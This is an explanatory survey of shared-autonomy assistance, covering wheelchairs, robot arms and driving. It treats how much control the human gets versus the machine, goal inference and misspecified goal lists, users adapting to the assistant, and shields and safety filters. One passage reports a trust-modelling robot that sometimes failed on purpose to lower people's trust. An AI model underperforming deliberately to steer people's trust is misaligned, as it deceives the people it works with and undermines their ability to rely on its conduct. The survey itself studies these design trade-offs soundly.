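An assistant that overrides more commands will prevent more mistakes, but it will also discard more good decisions. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a driving simulator. A scripted driver proposed a correct plan, meaning one that avoids collisions and completes the route, in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. A program then chose between the driver's plan and the car's own.

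A program that followed fixed rules accepted only 53% to 60% of the driver's correct plans. Such rules can forbid crossing a solid yellow line, even when that is the sensible way around an open car door. More than a third of the plans the program did accept were wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues' own program, which uses an AI model that interprets camera images and text, accepted every correct plan from all three drivers. It accepted no wrong plans from the best driver, but a fifth of the plans it accepted from the worst driver were wrong. Designers who had tested the program only with the best driver would have missed this. The drivers were scripts, so these figures measure the programs' judgement and not how people would react to it.

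A user's mistakes can also go uncorrected when the machine has inferred the goal correctly. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) gives the example of a user who is clearing a table and steers the robot towards the worse of two bottles. Many assistance methods assume that users are always right about their goal, so they help this user reach that bottle faster. In another example, a user intends to stack a heavy item on a fragile one, so inferring the goal more accurately would only make the assistant more effective at helping the user cause damage.

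Slips at the controls are a simpler case, because the user would immediately say they were unintended. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) model the physical action that a user intended separately from the one that the interface measured. The assistant can then correct a slip instead of treating it as what the user wanted. They tested this with ten people. It doesn't help with the heavy item, because that user pressed the buttons they meant to press.

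### Who should have the final say

Lowering the human weight b reduces the error bound, because the designers' errors about the person enter the blend in proportion to b. But it also increases the effect of errors in the autonomy strategy, such as a wrong goal or an inaccurate model of the room, which enter in proportion to 1 − b.

Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this second kind of error with IRL-based assistance. An expert drove a simulated vehicle along a road, and an algorithm inferred a reward from the recordings. Twelve graduate students then steered the vehicle. In half of the scenarios, Scobee used a reward inferred from a version of the road that was wider in places, so the assistance treated some of the ground beside the real road as safe.

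The students tried two forms of assistance. With input mixing, the machine replaced their steering direction with the one it rated best within 22.5 degrees. With haptic feedback, it pushed the control handle towards the direction it rated best, but the student's hand always set the vehicle's direction. When the reward was wrong, students left the road significantly more often with input mixing and felt less in control. Input mixing kept them on the harder road better than haptic feedback did if the reward was right.

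The students had no significant preference between the two forms of assistance with the right reward, but they strongly preferred haptic feedback with the wrong reward on the hard road. Farhadi and colleagues likewise warn that people lose trust in systems that often override them without a clear reason.

In the wheelchair room, the designers know more than the user about the cleaner but less about where the user wants to go. Each state has a single human weight that applies to both avoiding the cleaner and choosing the destination, so a weight low enough to prevent a crash beside the cleaner also lets the assistant choose the destination in that state.

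## What happens when the person adapts to the assistance or changes goal?

Cubuktepe and colleagues assume that a person issues every command to satisfy the specification and takes no account of the assistant. This assumption rules out a driver who sets off for the door and then decides to go to the window, or one who notices the chair veering off and steers harder against it.

The assistant gives the driver a reason to break the assumption:

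1. The designers record the driver without assistance and infer a human strategy.
2. The finished assistant sometimes makes the chair do something other than what the driver commanded.
3. The driver notices, and either pushes harder for the original direction or relaxes and leaves the difficult parts to the assistant.
4. The driver's commands now follow a strategy that the recordings don't contain, so the guarantee no longer covers them.
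5. If the designers refit the human strategy to the new commands, they mix up what the driver wants with how the driver reacts to the assistant.

Cubuktepe and colleagues suggest refining the inferred human strategy with further commands, recorded before they are blended with the assistant's. This keeps the assistant's choices out of the data, but the data still include the driver's reactions to those choices.

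### Pushing back in a single state

Suppose that in one cell a user wants the chair to go left 70% of the time and right otherwise. The human weight is b = 0.5, and the assistant goes left 20% of the time. If the user commands "left" 70% of the time, the chair goes left only 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45% of the time. To get 70%, the user would have to command "left" with a probability h such that

0.5h + 0.1 = 0.7, so h = 1.2

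A user cannot command "left" 120% of the time. The closest they can get is to command it every time, which makes the chair go left 60% of the time. Designers who ignore the assistant's effect will then infer that the user is certain about going left. In the Boltzmann model, no finite difference in value fits a user who never commands "right".

Designers who know that the user is compensating can reverse the calculation:

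| Commands that are "left" | What the user wants, if they ignore the assistant | What the user wants, if they compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% or more |

When a user compensates for the assistant, the chair moves exactly as they want unless they have reached 0% or 100%, so its movements are better evidence of their wishes than their commands are. If a user ignores the assistant, their commands are the better evidence.

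Refitting can make the conflict worse. Suppose the specification allows the chair to go left at most 45% of the time in this cell. The user's compensation raises the rate to 60%, which breaks the limit. The designers refit the model and find that the user now always commands "left". At b = 0.5, the user's commands alone send the chair left 50% of the time, so the designers have to cut the human weight to 0.45 and make the assistant always go right. The limit holds again because the user can't command "left" any more often. But the chair now overrides 55% of the user's commands, compared with 31% before the user began to compensate.

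A compensating driver can also undo a repair completely. For one wheelchair driver, Cubuktepe and colleagues raised the success probability from 0.546 to 0.7 by changing action probabilities by at most three percentage points. If the human weight were 0.5 everywhere, the driver could cancel those changes by shifting their own command probabilities by at most 0.03 / 0.5, or six percentage points, as long as none reached 0% or 100%. The success probability would then return to 0.546. A driver probably wouldn't fight a swerve they understood, since nobody wants to crash. But this driver can't predict the cleaner, so some swerves will seem pointless.

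Relaxing is also risky, because in the five-state example a user who leaves caution to the assistant becomes bolder than the designers inferred, which breaks the limit. If the designers refit the model, they have to lower the human weight, so the assistant does more and the user has even more reason to relax.

### What happens over repeated sessions

People adapt quickly. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants shared control of a robotic hand that also acted on its own. Their average completion time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. Completion times alone don't show how much of this improvement came from adapting to the hand's autonomy and how much from ordinary practice at the task.

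*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a user who adapted to the assistance. The user controlled a mobile robot at home with muscle signals and could ask it for objects by name. Over several sessions, the user began to place objects where the robot's camera could see them, and to ask for a "cup with lid" instead of a "cup". Shared autonomy improved, and by the final day it was faster than direct control. But a program that treated the new wording as a preference would wrongly infer that the user had begun to prefer cups with lids.

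Assistance can also affect how well people drive without it. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes an assistant that steers people towards situations they are ready to learn from. In two simulated driving tasks with 60 participants, it improved unassisted skill by up to seven times as much as blending did, and led to half as many collisions as practising alone. A strategy recorded before assistance begins may therefore become outdated, at a rate that depends partly on the kind of assistance.

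### When the robot changes the person's mind

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the robot estimates how willing the person is to adapt. A person's adaptability α is the probability that, on seeing the robot head for a different goal, they switch to that goal at the next step. If the robot initially considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. The estimate drops to 0.25 after the person clearly refuses to switch once, and to 0.17 after a second refusal.

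In the experiment, the robot earned 11 for taking the better of two bottles first and 10 for taking the other. It lost up to 0.32 for each step on which it and the person disagreed, so about three steps at the full penalty would cancel the advantage of the better bottle. Without this penalty, the robot would have ignored the person, because the joystick only gave it information and didn't move it directly.

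Each of the 51 participants chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. Two of the 17 participants whose robot followed them changed goal. With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 changed goal at least once, and nine ended the last of three trials with the better bottle. Participants trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than one that always went for the better bottle, and about as much as the one that followed them.

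IRL applied to the last trial would suggest that more than half of the adaptive group preferred the robot's bottle, although all of them had first chosen the other one. This does little harm here because the robot's choice was right. A robot with the wrong goal could lead people to switch in the same way, and their commands would then appear to confirm that goal.

### Trust and workload as hidden variables

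Whether a user pushes back or relaxes probably depends on how much they trust the assistant and how busy they are, neither of which is visible in the chair's position. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can model this. It is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden, so a program has to estimate it from what it observes. For example, suppose a user commands "left" 70% of the time when they trust the assistant and every time when they don't. If trust and distrust are equally likely at first, three "left" commands in a row raise the probability of distrust to 74%.

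Cubuktepe, Jansen and Topcu extended their repair method to POMDPs in "Shared Control with Human Trust and Workload Models", a chapter in *Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (Annaswamy, Khargonekar and colleagues, 2023). The repair problem is harder for POMDPs, and they solve it through a series of convex approximations. Such methods generally find a good solution but, unlike bisection in an ordinary MDP, don't guarantee the best one.

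In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot that modelled human trust cleared a table with 201 people in simulation and 20 in person. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to reduce it, because too much trust made the team perform worse. Failing on purpose would be unacceptable in a wheelchair assistant, where it could cause a crash.

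One hidden variable may not be enough to model how a person adapts to assistance. *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) reports a study of 24 people operating a robot remotely. The robot's level of autonomy affected both their trust and their mental workload, but there was no clear interaction between the two. Designers therefore can't assume that a user with a lower mental workload also trusts the assistant more.

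### People who know that the machine is learning from them

In an assistance game, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows that reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the person can do better by departing from the behaviour that standard IRL assumes.

In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The robot assumes that the person makes whichever item is worth more at that moment.

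| The person makes | Value now | The robot then makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If the person makes two staples, the robot can infer only that they prefer staples, so it assumes a typical preference, which is far too strong for this person. Making one of each instead loses the person 0.02 now but gains them 4.1 later. It is the better choice whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot in this way.

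In one simulation, a person showed a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, a robot using maximum-entropy IRL inferred the reward more accurately from the teacher, even though the method assumes that the person acts like the expert.

A person who adapts in order to teach can help inference, but this could still undermine the wheelchair's guarantee. A volunteer who knows that the recordings will train an assistant might swerve around the cleaner in exaggerated arcs to show that avoiding crashes matters. The designers would learn what the volunteer wants, but they would also predict more careful driving than the chair will get in daily use, and the repair method depends on that prediction being right.

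Assistance games assume that the person knows their reward exactly and that it never changes, which excludes anyone still learning what they want. The best pair of strategies also requires the person and the robot to coordinate in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed the requirement that the person be rational and made larger games solvable. In its solutions, the simulated person still teaches, and the robot does better by interpreting the person's behaviour as teaching.

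People differ in how much they think about the machine. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses a level-k model to estimate this while the person and the robot work together. In such models, a level-0 person ignores the robot, a level-1 person responds to a robot that ignores them, and so on. In the single-state example, estimating the person's level means estimating which column of the table applies to them.

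### Changing goal during a task

A program that assumes a fixed goal takes longer to detect a change of goal the more commands it has already seen towards the old one. Suppose the only goals are a door and a window, and each command points towards the driver's current goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. If the driver switches to the window after ten commands towards the door, the program needs ten commands towards the window just to return to even odds.

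If the program instead allows a 5% chance of a change before each command, two commands are enough. The probability of the window rises from 2% to 22% and then to 57%. But two slips in a row look the same as a change of mind, and any two commands have a 4% chance of both being slips.

The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead. It takes turns with a person to cook one of 30 recipes, and keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions that might still matter. If none of these subsets fits any known way of making a recipe, the robot concludes that the person has switched recipes. It then keeps the actions that are common to many recipes, such as fetching fruit, and looks for a new recipe that fits them. The robot also does steps that are useful in many recipes itself, which leaves the person with the steps that reveal their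 goal.

Ghose and colleagues tested all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes with simulated people, who switched recipes at most once per task. Tasks took 28.7 steps on average when the person made no mistakes. After a switch, the robot identified the right recipe sooner with their method than with the three others, even when 10% of the person's actions were mistakes. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while an earlier method by Jain and Argall didn't identify the new recipe until the final step.

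The method would be hard to use in a wheelchair. It needs a list of all possible goals, doesn't allow an action to be repeated, and takes two to five seconds to choose each move. A driver repeats the same four commands, and with a noisy interface no sequence of them fully contradicts any goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) also notes that people may switch goals often or give commands unrelated to the task, which is harder to handle than a single clear switch.

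### Is a fixed human strategy good enough?

Modeling the user's strategy as fixed has clear advantages for a short, familiar task. Designers can check the model with existing software, and they don't need a theory of how the user will react. A wrong theory would also distort their estimate of what the user wants. If they assume that the user in the single-state example compensates for the assistant, but the user actually ignores it, they will mistake a 70% preference for going left for a 45% one.

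Users may adapt even if the repair is small. Suppose the repair lowers the probability of "left" from 70% to 67%. With a human weight of b = 0.5, the assistant chooses left 64% of the time, and the chair overrides 22% of the user's commands because the assistant makes its own random choice on half the steps. The user notices these overrides rather than the three-percentage-point drop. With b = 0.9, the chair overrides only about 5% of commands. A high human weight therefore does more than a small repair to keep the user's behaviour close to the recordings.

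The alternative is to design inference and assistance as one interaction. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) does part of this by training goal inference and assistance together. In a cursor task with 12 people, even the weakest performers improved by 12.3%. But joint training alone doesn't predict how a user will change over weeks of use, and Farhadi and colleagues list robust co-adaptation among the field's open challenges.

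Assuming a fixed strategy seems reasonable when designers set the goal, the trip is short and the human weight is high. Even then, designers should record the user again after a few practice runs with the assistant switched on, and recalculate the guarantee from those commands without changing the assistant. If they change it, the user will have to adapt again and the new recordings will be out of date. In a home, where designers don't set the goal and the user drives every day, they need a model of how the user responds to the assistant.

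## Can a protocol notice a misreading, or stay safe without knowing the intent?

A protocol can detect some misreadings, because a user who wants something unexpected often gives commands that the protocol's model can't explain. It can also keep the risk of a crash within a limit whatever the user commands, if the designers accept a lower human weight. In the five-state example, that guarantee halves the highest workable weight, from 0.582 to 0.291.

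### When the right goal is missing from the list

Programs that infer a user's goal usually start with a list of candidates. They update the probability of each goal g after every command:

new probability of g ∝ Pr(command | state, g) × old probability of g

The program then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The rescaled probabilities show only how the goals compare with one another, so a goal can get the highest probability even if it explains the commands very badly.

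Suppose the list contains a door and a window, but the user wants to reach an armchair and keeps commanding "left". In these cells, someone heading for the door would command "left" with probability 0.10, and someone heading for the window with probability 0.05, so each command doubles the odds of the door over the window. The last two columns show what happens if the designers add a third possibility, "neither", with a starting probability of 1% and all four directions equally likely.

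| "Left" commands so far | Door, with two goals listed | Door, with "neither" added | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 64% | 3% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% | 22% |
| 5 | 97% | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

After ten commands, the program with two goals assigns the door a probability close to 1. Yet someone heading for the door would give those ten commands only once in ten billion attempts, and someone pressing buttons at random would be about 9,500 times as likely to give them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that methods that track uncertainty in this way estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

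In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated robot arm a perfect path to a goal missing from its list. The probability it assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. If the robot had set its share of control according to that probability, the user would have had no control.

Adding "neither" as a possible explanation fixes the example, but it becomes the most likely explanation only after five commands, which is over a third of a 14-move trip.

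### Inferring how far to trust the model

A more flexible version of "neither" uses a parameter β in the Boltzmann model:

Pr(action) ∝ exp(β · Q)

If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, as they are under "neither". If β is large, the person almost always takes the best action for the assumed goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing now, rather than how rational the person is, the traditional reading. When someone walks around a spill that the robot can't see, the robot should trust its predictions less, even though the person is acting rationally.

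Their program keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule as the person moves. It can update β and the goal together if there are only a few possible goals. Between observations, it moves the probabilities slightly closer to one another, so that old evidence counts for less and confidence can change during a walk.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking 48 paths and replayed the paths to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. They compared a drone that adapted β with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal that wasn't on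 the drone's list, all three kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed the approach further in a 2019 journal article.

### Returning control to the user

A drone that loses confidence in its predictions can give people more room. The equivalent in shared control is to give the user more of the control. Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate β for each known goal:

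β = t · k / (2 · (λ + excess cost))

Here, t is the number of time steps so far, and k is the number of independent directions in which the user can command the robot. The excess cost is how much worse the user's path is than the best path to that goal. The constant λ stops β from becoming infinite when the path is perfect. The robot then uses the β for the most likely goal and gives the user a 1/β share of control, or full control if β is below 1.

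With t = 10, k = 2 and a negligible λ, an excess cost of 2 gives β = 5, so the user's share is 20%. An excess cost of 20 gives β = 0.5, so the user has full control.

Eleven people tried this on a simulated arm. For a goal the robot knew, the method was about as good as ordinary blending, and better than no assistance. For two tasks the robot didn't know, ordinary blending pulled people towards the wrong goal. Zurek and colleagues' method took significantly less effort than blending and produced smaller errors, and was practically indistinguishable from no assistance. Each participant then demonstrated the new tasks five times, and the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to add them to its list. After that, its help reduced effort on both tasks.

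Low confidence doesn't always mean that a goal is missing, though. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy user with a familiar goal may look like someone with a new one. This is a serious problem for brain-computer interfaces, because if the decoder garbles many commands, the robot may hand over full control to the person who most needs help.

Returning control to the user can also break the specification, as it would for the coin-flipping user in the five-state example. In the wheelchair room, the wheelchair should keep avoiding the cleaner even when it is unclear where the user wants to go.

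### Acting on all the likely goals

A program can do harm by acting on its best guess too early, even when the person's actual goal is among its candidate goals. BRACE, the program in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, bases its level of assistance on the probabilities of all the candidate goals and on nearby obstacles.

For example, suppose the best level of assistance is 0.2 for one goal and 0.8 for another, and the program gives these goals probabilities of 60% and 40%. Let the loss be half the squared distance from the best level. A program that acts only on the likelier goal chooses 0.2 and has an expected loss of 0.072. One that weighs both goals by their probabilities chooses 0.44 and has an expected loss of 0.043. If the best level were the same for both goals, weighing them would not reduce the loss.

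In the cursor task with 12 people, BRACE's assistance started at about 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 92.5% with the best competing program and 72.1% without assistance. Average completion times were 3.3, 5.1 and 8.4 seconds, respectively. When the researchers hid the goal probabilities from the part of BRACE that sets the assistance, the success rate fell by 7.4% and tasks took 27% longer.

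These results are impressive, but the true goal was always on the list. BRACE normalises its probabilities over the listed goals, so if the true goal were missing, it could become as confident that the person wanted the door as the program in the armchair example was.

### Proposing new goals

Fu and colleagues try to keep the list up to date. They use a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden through a changing set of guesses. Here each guess is a possible goal:

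1. A large language model receives a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as opening the oven, in many parallel answers.
2. The program merges answers that mean the same thing. It stops once it estimates a 95% chance that another answer would repeat an earlier one. The estimate is 1 minus the share of answers that have come up only once, so one such answer in 20 is enough to stop.
3. The user's joystick commands raise or lower each goal's probability, which can't exceed 95%.
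4. If the commands point away from the assistance for every goal, the robot returns full control and tells the language model that its proposals failed.

The cap in step 3 makes mistakes easier to reverse. If each new command favours another goal by two to one, a program that assigns 95% probability to the wrong goal needs five commands to switch to the other one, while a program that assigns 99.9% needs ten.

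The test in step 4 catches only large mismatches, because "away" means an angle of more than 90 degrees. A user whose true goal lies 60 degrees from the oven will still get help towards the oven. But the user can easily overrule this help, because the robot's share of control is small. In scenes where the robot began without prepared skills, users succeeded in every trial by their third attempt, after the language model had used their earlier corrections to write new skills.

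The program in *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a list of goals either. It finds graspable regions in a camera image and updates the probability that each is the target as the arm moves. In tests on recordings from a real robot arm, the right target was among its candidates in all 20 steps of three household tasks. On average, the program settled on the right target after 3.7 seconds, almost 50 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. Its prediction then stayed correct 96.4% of the time, but only 67.4% in one step with small, similar tea bags.

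All the recordings came from one operator who worked slowly, taking between 23 and 96 seconds to attempt a grasp. The robot gave no assistance, so the operator never had to deal with a wrong prediction. GUIDER's candidates are also limited to things to grasp, so none would fit a user who wanted to push a box aside.

### Showing the user what the machine has inferred

Users can correct a wrong inference sooner if they know about it. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people use a robot arm to place groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The inference program and the blending rule were the same in every trial. Participants received no indication of the inferred goal in some trials, while in others they saw it on a screen or heard it through headphones, with or without the probabilities of the alternatives.

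All four forms of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot inferred the right goal and reduced how often its inference changed during a trial. Since the program was the same throughout, the improvement must have come from how people used the joystick. Adding the probabilities brought no consistent further gain. In the shelving task, 52% of participants liked the screen with probabilities best, but in the more cluttered sorting task, 48% preferred the screen that showed only the inferred goal. Trust rose significantly only in the sorting task with the goal-only screen, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

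The robot's movements can carry the same information. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, score each possible movement by

ln Pr(movement | inferred goal) − ln Pr(movement | most similar other goal)

A direct movement might have a probability of 0.30 under the inferred goal and 0.28 under the neighbouring goal, for a score of 0.07. A slight detour with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 scores 1.39. The robot picks a movement that balances this score against progress towards the goal.

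In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked participants which target the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, hardly better than guessing, and 96% of the time with a moderate emphasis on clear movement. In a test with a real arm and 15 people, clearer movement reduced users' effort by 27% but made the task 12% slower.

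Liu and colleagues didn't directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that a clear, forceful movement towards the wrong object could be harder to ignore. The user would know what had gone wrong, but would still need a way to stop the robot.

### Assuming the worst about the user

Designers can avoid relying on the inferred strategy for safety by planning for the most harmful commands a user could give. In Jansen and colleagues' five-state example, that user always takes the riskier action. The best response is an assistant that always takes the safer one. The blend then takes each risky action with probability b, so the specification requires

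(0.4 + 0.2b)² ≤ 0.21, which gives b ≤ 0.291

This is half the 0.582 that the inferred strategy allowed, because the inferred user takes risky actions half as often as the worst possible user. The table compares the two weights for three users.

| User | Risk at b = 0.582 | Commands replaced | Risk at b = 0.291 | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes a risky action | 0.160 | 0% | 0.160 | 0% |
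| Takes them half the time | 0.210 | 21% | 0.184 | 35% |
| Always takes them | 0.267 | 42% | 0.210 | 71% |

A careful user keeps full control at either weight, because the assistant always agrees with them. To guarantee safety, the assistant replaces 35% of the coin-flipping user's commands instead of 21%, even though the higher weight would have been safe for them. The bold user loses the most control, but is also the only one the higher weight doesn't keep within the limit.

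The same calculation works in a larger room. Let V(s) be the highest probability of a crash that any user could cause from state s, with V = 1 after a crash and V = 0 once the trip has ended safely. Then

V(s) = b(s) · max_α Σ_s′ P(s, α, s′) · V(s′) + (1 − b(s)) · min_α Σ_s′ P(s, α, s′) · V(s′)

The first term represents the user's most harmful command, and the second represents the assistant's safest one. In the example, V(s1) is 0.4 + 0.2b, and V(s0) is V(s1) squared. The designers solve the equation for every state and lower the human weights until V at the starting state is within the limit. The result also holds for users who get tired, change goals or push back against the assistance, because none of them can do more harm than the worst user.

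Most people aren't trying to crash, so designers may prefer to plan for a limited set of strategies, taking the maximum over that set instead of over all commands. If they assume the user takes risky actions at most 60% of the time, b can be as high as 0.49.

Recordings can justify such an assumption. If the user takes the risky action in half of 265 independent choices in each of the two states, the designers can be at least 98% confident that both probabilities are within the bound. But this guarantee again holds only if the user keeps behaving as they did in the recordings.

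Worst-case planning suits "don't crash" better than "reach the exit". If a user always steers away from the exit, no assistant can get them there in reasonable time unless the human weight is very low. Designers would do better to guarantee against crashes and leave reaching the exit to the user.

### Shields and safety filters

A low human weight limits the user even when every available command is safe. Suppose the cleaner is far away, the user commands "up" and the assistant prefers "right". With b = 0.291, the chair goes right 71% of the time for no safety reason.

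A shield removes this unnecessary interference by changing only unsafe commands. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields in 2018 for programs that learn by trial and error, but the proof doesn't depend on who issues the commands. Designers build a basic shield for "never crash" as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the machine has crashed.
2. Mark any other state in which every action could lead to a marked state.
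3. Repeat the second step until there are no new states to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, block the actions that could lead to a marked state.

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, so a machine that starts in one can avoid a crash forever. The shield may offer the user only the allowed actions, or wait for a command and replace it if it isn't allowed. The shield does nothing in an open part of the room.

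This works less well if some risk is unavoidable. In the five-state example, even the safest strategy reaches the bad state 16% of the time, so a shield that allows only actions certain to avoid that state would block every action. Designers could block only the riskier actions, but they would have to do so in both s0 and s1, because blocking them in just one state leaves a worst-case risk of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The user would then have no choices left. The blend with b = 0.291 is gentler because it lets through 29% of risky commands at random and never changes a safe one.

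Safety filters apply the same idea to continuous commands, such as steering and braking. Many use a safety value: roughly, how much clearance a vehicle could keep from now on if it did everything possible to avoid a collision. A conventional filter may wait until this value is almost zero and then take over abruptly. A control barrier function intervenes earlier by limiting how quickly the value can shrink. A typical rule is

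safety value after the command ≥ (1 − η) × safety value now

With η = 0.25, a clearance of 2 metres may shrink to no less than 1.5 metres in the next step and 1.125 metres in the one after. The filter chooses the command that is closest to the user's and obeys this rule. With η = 1, it would intervene only when the clearance was about to run out.

*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter of this kind for racing drivers. A neural network learns the safety value of each command from experience, so the designers don't need equations for how the car moves. However, the learned values are approximations, so the filter can't be more reliable than the network.

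### Is worst-case design too restrictive?

One objection is that an assistant that prepares for a reckless user will frustrate a sensible one. The coin-flipping user in the table could fairly complain that the lower weight takes away control they could safely have kept.

The driving experiment in *Safety with Agency* suggests that a safety filter can help real users with little loss of comfort or sense of control. The experiment compared the paper's filter with unassisted driving and with a conventional filter, using driving data and drivers' opinions. The new filter improved safety and satisfaction over unassisted driving without reducing drivers' comfort or sense of control. It was also as robust as the conventional filter, and drivers had greater comfort, satisfaction and sense of control with it. A smooth early correction can therefore leave drivers feeling more in control than an abrupt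 one at the last moment.

A racetrack may be an easier case for a safety filter than a home. Drivers want to stay on the track and avoid other cars, so the filter rarely blocks something they want. A wheelchair user often wants to get close to things, such as a table, and a filter that enforces a wide clearance would often get in the way.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. The assistant uses the inferred goal to decide how to help, and a separate filter blocks dangerous commands from either the user or the assistant. When confidence in the goal drops, the assistant stops helping but the filter stays on, so the user is still protected from the cleaner. A wrong guess then wastes time without raising the risk above the filter's limit.

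### What still has to be true

A guarantee that doesn't depend on the user still depends on the model of the environment. Suppose the designers of the five-state example underestimated the probability of moving towards the bad state by 0.05 for every action. The worst-case risk at b = 0.291 is then 0.258 instead of 0.210.

The machine must also be able to override the user. If one override in ten fails, the bold user's risk rises to 0.223. Assistance that only pushes back through the control handle can't provide a worst-case guarantee, because a determined user can overpower it.

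Finally, the specification must describe the right danger. A shield against collisions with the cleaner won't stop the chair from rolling down a staircase that the designers left out of the model.

Even if all these conditions hold, the machine may do something the user doesn't want. If the user wants the light switch by the door and the program has "exit" on its list, their commands will fit "exit" perfectly. The program's confidence will stay high, and a filter won't stop the chair from going through the doorway if the trip is safe. A screen that showed "exit" would let the user see the mistake before the chair reached the door, but they would need a button or a spoken command to reject it, since steering towards the switch would only add evidence for "exit".
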